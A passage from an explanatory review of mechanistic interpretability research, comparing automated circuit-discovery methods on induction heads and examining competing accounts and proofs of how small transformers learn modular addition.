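All three methods generally reached a lower divergence when activations were replaced with zeros than with corrupted activations, although zeros should do more damage. This remains unexplained, but Conmy and colleagues suggest that zeros may particularly disrupt the components that work against the task.

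### Searching a network with shuffled weights

A method that searches hundreds of edges might find a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour by chance. To check for this, Conmy and colleagues built "reset networks" by shuffling the entries of each layer's query, key and value matrices along one dimension. Shuffling destroys the computation but preserves many statistics of the activations, such as their average size in each layer. They then used each method to search the shuffled network for a subgraph whose predictions matched those of the original trained model. A shuffled network cannot perform induction, so any apparent success is a false positive.

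All three methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network, which suggests that they detect something real there. But when zeros replaced the deleted parts, HISP and Subnetwork Probing also reduced the divergence on the shuffled network. Subnetwork Probing did so to some extent with corrupted activations too. The researchers conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

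The control needs no reference circuit, so researchers can use it on behaviours that nobody has explained. Passing it does not show that a method chose the right edges in the trained network, because a search could pass and still return only half of the real circuit.

### Redundant heads and OR gates

ACDC can do exactly that when two components are interchangeable. Conmy and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a toy transformer whose two heads output x and y, each equal to 1, and whose MLP layer computes

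1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, so this is an OR gate. ACDC tries removing the first head. The output stays at 1, so it deletes that head for good. Removing the second head now changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The returned circuit contains one head, although both feed the gate, and the order of the search decides which one.

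The other methods also fail. Subnetwork Probing recovers one of the two inputs along with several unnecessary nodes, and HISP recovers neither. When both heads are on, a small change in either does not affect the output, so the gradient HISP relies on is zero.

Induction heads working in parallel can cause the same problem even when they are not perfectly redundant. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens that would otherwise score equally, and each of two induction heads adds 4 to the logit of the correct one. With both heads, the correct token has a probability of 99.97%. Removing one head lowers this to 98.2% and raises the divergence by only 0.016. Removing the other lowers the probability to 50% and raises the divergence by a further 0.67. At any threshold between those two increases, ACDC keeps one head and discards the other.

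In its published examples on the two-layer model, ACDC kept both induction heads, so neither head could fully replace the other on that data. A model with many similar heads would be harder to search. An ACDC circuit can reproduce the model's behavior and still omit components that contribute to it, as can a high-scoring hypothesis written by hand.

### Statistical tests of the circuit that ACDC found

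*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests six circuits from the literature against three properties of an ideal circuit. For induction, it uses the circuit that ACDC found when it set deleted edges to zero, so the induction results apply to ACDC's output and not to the minimal account.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. If it does, each should beat the other on about half of all inputs, and the researchers allow a range of 40% to 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and runs what is left. If the circuit was responsible for all of the model's performance, the remainder's performance on an input should be unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test checks for useless edges. Since nobody knows which edges of a real circuit are useless, the researchers add random paths to the circuit,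 assume that these do nothing, and measure the effect of cutting them. Cutting an edge of the original circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these random cuts.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | passes (0.669) | passes |
| Indirect objects | 24% | fails (0.01) | fails |
| Later years | 7% | fails (below 0.001) | fails |
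| Docstrings | 10% | fails (0.01) | passes |
| Two compiled programs | same performance | passes (1.000) | passes |

The compiled programs pass all three tests, and their equivalence holds by construction. None of the circuits from trained models passes the equivalence test. The induction circuit does best of these, passing two of the three tests. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not reject the hypothesis, although the caption of the paper's results table contradicts the text on what the ticks mean. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful because, according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

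The induction circuit's passes on the minimality and independence tests are weaker evidence than they look. ACDC had already deleted the edges whose removal made little difference, so a pass on minimality is close to what one would expect. Passing the independence test means only that the test detected no dependence, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often it would miss a real dependence.

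The circuit's failure on the equivalence test is also hard to interpret. The test counts how often a circuit beats the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that was a thousandth worse on every input would score 0%. ACDC's circuit scored 3%, which shows that it is consistently worse than the model, but not by how much.

The circuit may fail the equivalence test but pass the independence test because some heads outside it improve the induction heads' matching but can't do anything useful on their own. The layer-0 heads that Redwood had to add to the minimal account could be among them, although Shi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

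They also ran more lenient tests against randomly chosen circuits. The induction circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They conclude that existing circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random, and they warn that circuits change with the experimental set-up. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly notes that using different replacement values in ablation may lead to different circuits for the same model and task.

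### Faster searches with gradients

ACDC has to run the model separately for each edge. That is easy with 305 edges but slow with the roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), runs the model on a normal and a corrupted text, then makes one backward pass to calculate how sensitive the score L is to each edge. The estimated effect of corrupting an edge is

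(e_corrupted − e_normal) · ∂L/∂e_normal

where e is the activation that the edge carries. The method then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

EAP cannot use KL divergence as its score. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the intact model, so its gradient is zero for every edge, and so are EAP's estimates. Syed and colleagues used task scores instead. They tested EAP on indirect object identification, docstring completion and the greater-than task, but not on induction, and found that it matched the published circuits better than ACDC overall.

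On the docstring task, EAP's estimates correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27) with the effects measured by actually patching each edge. EAP thus agreed well with circuits that people had found by hand even though it estimated causal effects poorly, which is a reason to be careful with scores based on reference circuits. Syed and colleagues also note that human-found circuits are imperfect. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

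EAP also fails on the OR gate, for the same reason as HISP. A later variant, integrated gradients, can avoid this. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a version that applies all the patches partially, in several steps from normal to corrupted, and combines the gradients. In the OR gate, x and y would fall together from 1 to 0. The output does not respond to either until both are below one half, then responds equally to both. Each head therefore gets half the credit, regardless of search order.

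*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses integrated gradients to study how protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids, detect repeated segments, a task related to induction. The researchers averaged the importance of each head and MLP layer over 500 pairs of inputs, then looked for a circuit just large enough to reach 85% faithfulness. They repeated this five times on fresh samples to check that similarities and differences between the circuits for different tasks were consistent. ACDC's single result for each threshold doesn't include such a stability check. But the circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so they don't show which ones feed into which.

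*MechRL* (2026) criticises existing methods for starting from scratch on every behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train a single agent to delete edges across many behaviours, and reports that the agent's procedure transfers to behaviours not used in training.

### Searching by attention pattern

Another approach takes less computation because it looks for heads with the right attention pattern instead of searching the graph. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) ranks heads by how much their outputs vary with content over the course of training. It then selects heads that attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, usually with at least 50 times the weight of uniform attention. To test the selected heads, it sets them to zero and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers. The paper reports a causally necessary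 induction circuit of three to six heads in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters.

The comparison with random heads is a good control, but the evidence is uneven. The smallest model could not do the induction task well enough, so Xu tested it on retrieving a code word from earlier in the text instead. In his check of the selection threshold, the three largest models had baseline scores of only 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80%, so removing heads could not lower their accuracy by much.

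*Phase Space Attention* (2026) shows why the ablation step is necessary. If a block of 50 random tokens repeats exactly, the token that followed the earlier copy is always 49 positions back. A head can attend there by position alone, without matching tokens or relying on a previous-token head. The paper's experiments on 192 small models vary the distance between repeats. Attending at the best fixed distance then gets 6.5% of answers right, against 0.8% for guessing. Even on this data, a head that attends at a fixed distance can produce a high induction score, so the paper uses a probe and ablation to distinguish token matching from fixed-distance attention. The objection also applies to the early practice of identifying induction heads on exactly repeated random tokens.

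Automated search can also look for operations in the weights. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe attention weights as combinations of elementary operations, such as "match a token with itself" or "shift back one position". In these terms, a previous-token head shifts back one position and an induction head matches tokens. The researchers use the amount of each operation to detect automatically which circuits a trained model has learned. This shows what a connection does, which an ACDC graph does not. They prove that, on a class of artificial tasks, weights that start as such combinations remain so during training. Their evidence that ordinary training also produces these combinations is experimental.

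### Why modular addition is a poor fit

Automated circuit search needs a graph in which some parts matter and others do not. The modular addition transformer has only four attention heads and one MLP layer, and it needs most of them. Even a perfect search over these parts would show only that the numbers pass from the embedding through the heads to the MLP layer and then to the output, which would be equally true of a network that used a completely different algorithm.

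The Fourier account is about directions inside those parts, such as those that hold the sine and cosine of each number's angle. Dividing the MLP layer into its 512 neurons would give ACDC more to search, but it would only list the useful neurons, not show that they compute waves. The natural units would be the waves at the five key frequencies, but a researcher would already need to know most of the answer to set up a graph with those units.

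Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, got around this by changing how the network is trained. In their brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), every neuron has a position in space, and long connections are expensive. The training loss includes an extra cost:

λ × Σ (length of connection × absolute size of its weight)

A larger λ pushes the network more strongly toward few, short connections. The program also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the wiring, because gradient descent alone can get stuck with long connections. Groups of neurons that work together tend to end up side by side, where they are visible in a drawing of the weights.

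The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs. It reached 100% accuracy, and its wiring formed three separate modules. In two of them the embeddings of the numbers lay on a circle, and in the third they formed a bow tie in three dimensions. Removing one module reduced accuracy to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module.

Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but the steep drops fit better with modules whose scores are added together. If three modules each computed the correct answer and the network took a majority vote, removing one would still leave two correct votes. In the Fourier account, the scores are summed, and a single circle barely separates the correct answer from the runner-up. The experiment does not settle this, because removing a module shows that the network's performance depends on it but not how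 later layers use its output.

BIMT has also been combined with automated search, though not on modular addition. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and searched for the neurons that detect closed loops, for instance by comparing an 8 with a 3. He reports that BIMT networks gave better and sparser circuits in less time than networks trained in other ways.

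Even when a modular addition network's wiring is visible, it is an unreliable reference circuit. Liu and colleagues repeated their training run after adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights. The modules mostly stayed in the same places, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different. Other random starting points also changed the number of modules.

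## Repeated training runs on modular addition: one task, several algorithms

Nanda and colleagues worked out the Fourier account of modular addition mainly on a single transformer. This reference circuit is useful for understanding other networks only if they use the same algorithm. Networks with different wiring, such as those from Liu and colleagues' repeated runs, may still do so. Other researchers have since trained thousands of networks on the task, and they disagree about how many algorithms those networks use.

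### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues began by using a Fourier transform to split the embedding matrix into waves of 56 possible frequencies. Only six of these had any appreciable size, and later layers used five of the six. As the inputs varied, one head's attention to the first number rose and fell at frequency 35, and one MLP neuron's activation did so at frequency 42. These patterns are unlikely to arise by chance, but they don't show what the network does with the waves.

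The matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits was more informative. Almost all of it consists of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's overall size. If the Fourier account is right, the MLP activations along those directions should follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in those activations. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits, a close fit given that it has only five adjustable weights for about 1.4 million logits.

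The researchers then replaced parts of the network with the formulas and measured the loss again:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only each neuron's cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |
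| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly. (The same ablations later supplied the paper's progress measures.)

This is strong evidence about what the MLP layer outputs, but weaker evidence about how the multiplication of the waves is split between the attention and MLP layers. Nanda and colleagues report that two of the four heads approximately compute products of waves, while the other two mainly enlarge the embeddings. They found broadly consistent results with other depths, training fractions and primes.

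### The clock and the pizza

In a normal transformer, attention weights depend on the input and multiply the values, so a head can form products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing every attention weight at one, so the attention layer could only add linear transformations of its inputs. The modified network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles.

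The researchers call the modified network's algorithm the pizza, to distinguish it from Nanda and colleagues' clock. It works as follows.

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the clock.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle at cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)). Its direction from the centre is half the summed angle, or exactly opposite to that if the first factor is negative.
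3. Double the direction to get the summed angle. Opposite directions double to the same angle, so the ambiguity disappears.
4. Compare the result with the angle of every candidate c.

Step 3 needs no multiplication of the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. At one frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

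pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is at 205.7 degrees. Doubling this gives 411.4 degrees, the angle of the correct answer, 1. But the midpoint is only 0.62 from the centre, so the correct answer's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.38 to 0.23. For 0 + 3, whose points are almost opposite each other, the lead is only 0.08. The clock would give both pairs a lead of 0.38.

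A network can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit Q responds to small changes in the two embeddings:

average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

where sim is cosine similarity and the average runs over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. A pizza starts by adding the two embeddings, so its logits respond identically to both and it scores 1. The clock formula implies an average of about zero.

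Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among input pairs with the same difference a−b, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal pizza scores 0 because the difference completely determines the logit. Zhong and colleagues treat scores below 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher scores as typical of clocks.

| | Constant attention | Normal attention |
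|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The constant-attention network closely matches the pizza algorithm. The other network matches the clock algorithm less closely, because its value of 33% is well above the zero that the clock formula implies.

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle in the embeddings and deleted everything else. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain differences between a and b, as the pizza account predicts. The normal-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

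The clock formula can explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in an ideal pizza's logits. Nanda and colleagues were not testing for a pizza, but the formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits. This strengthens the earlier evidence because it rules out a pure pizza.

To see what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. With M for the normal attention weights and J for a matrix of ones, they used

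M′ = αM + (1−α)J

and trained one-layer networks with values of the attention rate α drawn at random between 0 and 1. Low values mostly produced pizzas and high values mostly produced clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks switched at a higher α. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Following this trend, they trained networks of width 1,024 with fully normal attention and, after several tries, obtained a pizza. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore fall on opposite sides of the measures.

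### What the embeddings leave open

Circles in a plot of the embeddings show how the network represents its inputs, but not how it adds them. Some circles may hardly matter. The constant-attention network had three additional circles that put nearly opposite pairs close together, yet removing all three lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Similarly, later layers of Nanda and colleagues' network made little use of the sixth frequency in its embeddings.

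The absence of a circle is not conclusive either. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks in the mixing experiments had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circularity, and the figure for deeper networks was between 6% and 12%. Plots of the other embeddings showed lines and three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not explain.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes these shapes to which of the embeddings' principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, researchers plotted against each other. Two components with the same frequency form a circle, but two with different frequencies form a more complicated curve. This probably explains many of the pictures. It doesn't obviously explain the low percentages, because the circularity criterion tests whether each component is a single wave,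 and two pure waves of different frequencies would pass.

### The case for one algorithm

Three more recent studies bear on whether these networks are really so different. They vary and measure different things:

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Networks trained | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* | Architecture, depth, width, modulus, learning rate, weight decay | Adam optimiser; usually 90% of pairs for training | 500 per one-layer architecture at each of four widths; 5,000 modulo 66; ten per setting in a search over learning rates and weight decays | Waves in individual neurons |
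| Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* | Architecture, depth | Modulus 59; Adam; 90% of pairs for training | 703 with one hidden layer in the main text, 703 per architecture in the appendix; also 100 per model in tests of depth | Shape of groups of activations |
| Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | Architecture, depth, activation function, regularisation | Modulus 97; the same 20% of pairs for training | Five transformers and five MLPs in the comparison of architectures | Time taken to grok |

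The abstract algorithm in the first study is named after the Chinese remainder theorem. A number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. For example, 3, 10, 17 and so on have remainder 3 modulo 7, while 10, 23, 36 and so on have remainder 10 modulo 13, and only 10 is on both lists. A prime modulus can't be split like this, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer by giving high scores to candidates that are close together on its circle. The researchers call such a group an approximate coset. When several frequencies are combined, one candidate scores clearly higher than the rest.

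They estimate how many frequencies this takes if the network picks them at random. With modulus n, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Setting ρ to one half and δ to about 0.156 reduces this to m > ln n. The bound is 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113, where Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. The derivation relies on approximations, and the researchers acknowledge that other choices of ρ and δ can change the result significantly. The logarithmic growth is better supported, because it fits their frequency counts from trained networks over a wide range of moduli.

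Their main evidence is that, in the first layer of every architecture, most neurons' inputs to the ReLU are close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b at the same frequency. The researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100%. They counted a combination of learning rate and weight decay as passing only if all ten networks trained with it passed, and a large share of the combinations met this standard.

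This result is compatible with the findings of Zhong and colleagues, because the researchers behind it accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute their features very differently. They use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole network, not the circuit at one frequency, and they compare the two circuits to programs that carry out the same search procedure with different data structures.

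A description at that level rules out less because, according to the researchers' proof, any neuron that computes a wave activates on an approximate coset. It does exclude a network that memorises its training data. It fits one-layer MLPs without learned embeddings less well, since they use every available frequency rather than a logarithmic number. But it gives no reason to expect that one network will have trouble with nearly opposite pairs and another will not.

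### Does the clock occur in trained networks?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a stronger and more factual claim: that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They sort the neurons of a trained network by frequency and study the inputs to each group together. Suppose each neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts along the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's inputs depend only on the midpoint of a and b on the circle, and plotting them for all pairs gives a disc. If the shifts are independent, the plot is the surface of a doughnut. A clock, which would already have added the angles at this stage, would give a bare circle.

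The researchers downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and pizza algorithms. In the frequency group they plotted from each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. In an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of summed, the points formed a doughnut shape. These results indicate that even the supposed clock mostly adds its embeddings before the MLP layer. The evidence is good because the discs came from the networks in dispute, so differences in training can't explain them.

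They then trained many new networks, recorded which input pair activates each neuron most, and compared the distributions of these pairs between architectures. The statistical distance, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.03 between constant and normal attention, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the side-by-side MLP.

The further conclusion that the two kinds of attention implement the same algorithm is less well supported. The same type of distance, measured on gradient symmetricity, is 0.775, which the appendix calls a "very strong difference". The appendix also describes both transformers as far from simple vector addition, although the main text describes them as nearly the same as an MLP that adds its embeddings. Some neurons in the normal-attention networks receive an extra term in a+b, the kind of product the clock algorithm requires. The theorem that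 rules out the clock assumes that neurons have no such terms, so it can't show that the terms are unimportant. Learning rate and weight decay also differed between the architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

The findings seem to conflict partly because they come from different stages of the network. Nanda and colleagues found cos(w(a+b)) in the neurons' activations after the ReLU, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs before it. Both can be true if the MLP layer does most of the multiplying, though how it does so is a separate question.

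Researchers still disagree about whether normal-attention networks rely on the products that their attention computes. The replacement test in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* suggests that the networks often don't need these products, since they stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with simple waves. But accuracy is a lenient measure, because the correct answer can lose much of its lead over the wrong ones without the network making any errors. A more direct test would remove only the product terms and measure the change in loss and in the dependence on a−b.

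Manir and Rupa compare how long transformers and MLPs take to grok. On average, transformers generalised 50,800 steps after learning the training data, and MLPs 45,600 steps after, a ratio of 1.11. These times don't settle whether the two architectures learn the same algorithm, because two different algorithms could take equally long to learn. Manir and Rupa describe the hyperparameters as matched in their abstract, but they used a different optimiser and weight decay for each architecture.

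Their results show that comparing architectures at one training setting each is risky. Four-layer MLPs with the same activation function grokked in none of five runs at one combination of width, learning rate and weight decay, and in all five runs at another.

### What to mark a method on

If a new method reported that the constant-attention network uses the clock algorithm, it would be right about the circular embeddings and broadly right that the logits peak at the summed angle. It would be wrong about how the network computes those logits. It would also wrongly predict that the correct answer's logit leads by the same margin whether the two inputs are close together or nearly opposite on the circle. A single score for agreement with the reference circuit would hide this mix of right and wrong claims, so each claim should be scored on its predictions.

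The survey by Barez and colleagues describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. The clock and pizza algorithms both fit that description, and both also fit the description "approximate Chinese remainder theorem". A method that returns either description isn't wrong, but it deserves less credit than one that correctly predicts which inputs the network will handle poorly when only one circle is left.

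A good test would use two networks with similar-looking embeddings, one from each end of the range of attention rates, without revealing which is which. The method's description of each network should predict how the correct logit varies with a−b and what happens when researchers delete circles. Researchers can check both predictions without agreeing on what to call the algorithm, which is especially important for the normal-attention network. If the clock were the reference circuit, a method that described this network as adding first and multiplying in the MLP would fail, even though the discs suggest that the description would be largely right.

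## Exhaustive checks and proofs on modular addition and related group tasks

Researchers can check any claim about the p = 113 network's behaviour on all 12,769 inputs, whereas tests on induction heads have to use samples of text. But an exhaustive check would take just as much computation, and succeed just as well, on a network that had memorised the entire addition table, so testing an explanation requires a task that becomes easier when the explanation is right.

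### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Someone who understands a network should be able to do this with far less computation than running it on every input. A compact proof consists of a quick calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy.

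The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so a bad explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Without any calculation, a proof can guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%, which researchers call a vacuous bound. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less computation.

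A compact proof is a stricter test than ablation because it must hold even if the unexplained parts of the network take the worst possible values.

Gross and colleagues developed the method on networks that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. Running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The 151 trained networks average 99.92% accuracy.

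A proof that needs less computation uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages, so it only has to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that avoids going through every triple of numbers takes only 2²¹ operations, but it guarantees only 70.2%.

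Some of the proofs that need the least computation assume that the attention scores depend only on the size of each number. Among networks compared under the same kind of proof, those that came closer to meeting this assumption had tighter bounds, although the correlation was moderate (R² = 0.41 in the clearest case). This supports using the tightness of a bound to measure how faithful an explanation is.

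### How the MLP layer multiplies

The explanation of modular addition had a gap that made a compact proof impossible. Nanda and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer computes one from the other, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out (*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, 2024). Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the layer's behaviour by running every input through it. Gromov had a formula for neurons that square their inputs, but Yip and colleagues do not think his evidence is sufficient to show that trained networks follow it.

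They studied a network that adds modulo 59 and has fixed attention, the kind that Zhong and colleagues call a pizza. Its 512 neurons fall into groups by frequency. With w for the angle of one step on the circle, as before, a neuron with phase φᵢ works roughly as follows:

1. It receives cos(wa + φᵢ) + cos(wb + φᵢ), which equals 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ).
2. It applies ReLU.
3. The neuron adds the result to the logit of each candidate c, multiplied by a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φᵢ).

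Surprisingly, the phase doubles in the third step. At frequency 12, a linear fit of the output phases against the input phases has an R² above 0.99.

The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron in the group, so it only scales the total. What remains is a sum over neurons. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under a curve. Its position is the neuron's phase, its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights, and its height is the product of the ReLU output and the cosine in step 3. As the number of neurons grows, the total area approaches an integral that has an exact solution:

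∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the Fourier account requires. The integral works because cutting off the lower half of a wave creates a component at twice the original frequency. The doubled phases in the output weights pick out that component and cancel the others, so half the summed angle becomes the whole summed angle.

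For example, only eight neurons, with phases 45 degrees apart, can compute 3 + 5 modulo 7. If we ignore the common factor, the rectangles give the correct answer, 1, a score of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the exact integral. The highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.39.

The integral also allows a cheap error bound. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum errors requires only the phases and widths, not the inputs, so a single calculation covers every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues add a term for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. As a percentage of the integral's average size, the errors are:

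| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Guaranteed maximum error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The bounds are informative because they are below 100%, the error from predicting zero every time, but they are at least ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this difference to their incomplete understanding of the integration, because they could not efficiently calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. At frequency 12, the gaps between phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. Randomly scattered phases would be almost as even, so the cancellation does not come from regular spacing.

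The researchers trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. These 100 networks use 358 frequencies between them. In 82% of these cases, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median guaranteed maximum error for those cases was 0.40. The vacuous bound is 0.85.

The bound covers only part of the MLP layer's computation. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the figures above are for the |x| half at each neuron's main frequency. An appendix bounds the whole ReLU function, but the bound for frequency 12 is worse than vacuous, and those for the other three frequencies are between 81% and 95% of the vacuous level. The proof also leaves out smaller contributions to the logits, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

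The half of ReLU that the bound leaves out affects whether the clock or pizza formula fits better. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in this network's logits, even though fixed attention cannot multiply the inputs, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |x| half, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

They traced the difference to most neurons also responding weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the extra term raises the correct answer's logit where the pizza algorithm is weakest. A network can therefore add its embeddings first and still produce logits that resemble those of the clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit to the clock formula is thus poor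 evidence about where their network multiplies.

### Testing the steps in sequence

Palumbo and colleagues tested the original p = 113 network and used axioms instead of a proof. They split the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. For each step they learn two translations, one from the network's activations to the quantities in the explanation and one back again. They then apply four tests:

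| | One step by itself | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Starting from the network's own state, does the step predict the next state? | Starting from the input alone, does the explanation arrive at the network's state? |
| Final answer | Does the answer stay the same when the step replaces the matching component? | Does the answer stay the same when the explanation replaces everything so far? |

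An explanation satisfies an axiom with error ε if the two sides disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For Nanda and colleagues' account, Palumbo and colleagues report an ε of 0.000335 and describe this as perfect matching. This ε is the upper end of a confidence interval, so it would be above zero even if no mismatches were found. If there were no mismatches, a bound of this size corresponds to a test on about 8,940 inputs, which is the number of pairs that the network did not see in training. Testing all 12,769 pairs would have given an exact result instead of a statistical estimate.

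The more serious weakness is how the tests compare internal states. These states are continuous numbers that never match exactly, so the researchers have to decide which differences to ignore. For the embeddings, they round to three decimal places. For the second step, which computes the cosine and sine of the summed angle, they count two states as equal if both have the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded these values to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible value.

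The tests therefore confirm that the second step's output leads to the right answer, but not that this output is the cosines and sines in the explanation. An error that shrinks these values without changing the answer could pass, such as the pizza algorithm's dependence on a−b. The explanation also describes the layers as computing the summed angle without specifying how the neurons do it, so it could satisfy the axioms and still have the gap that Yip and colleagues found.

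Palumbo and colleagues' other case study shows how much a comparison of final answers can miss. They trained a network to judge whether a logical formula can be true, and wrote a simpler and a more complex explanation of what its neurons detect. The simpler explanation didn't match the neurons' states on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the more complex one. Yet when the explanations replaced that part of the network, the simpler one changed the final answer only 0.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the more complex one.

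### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

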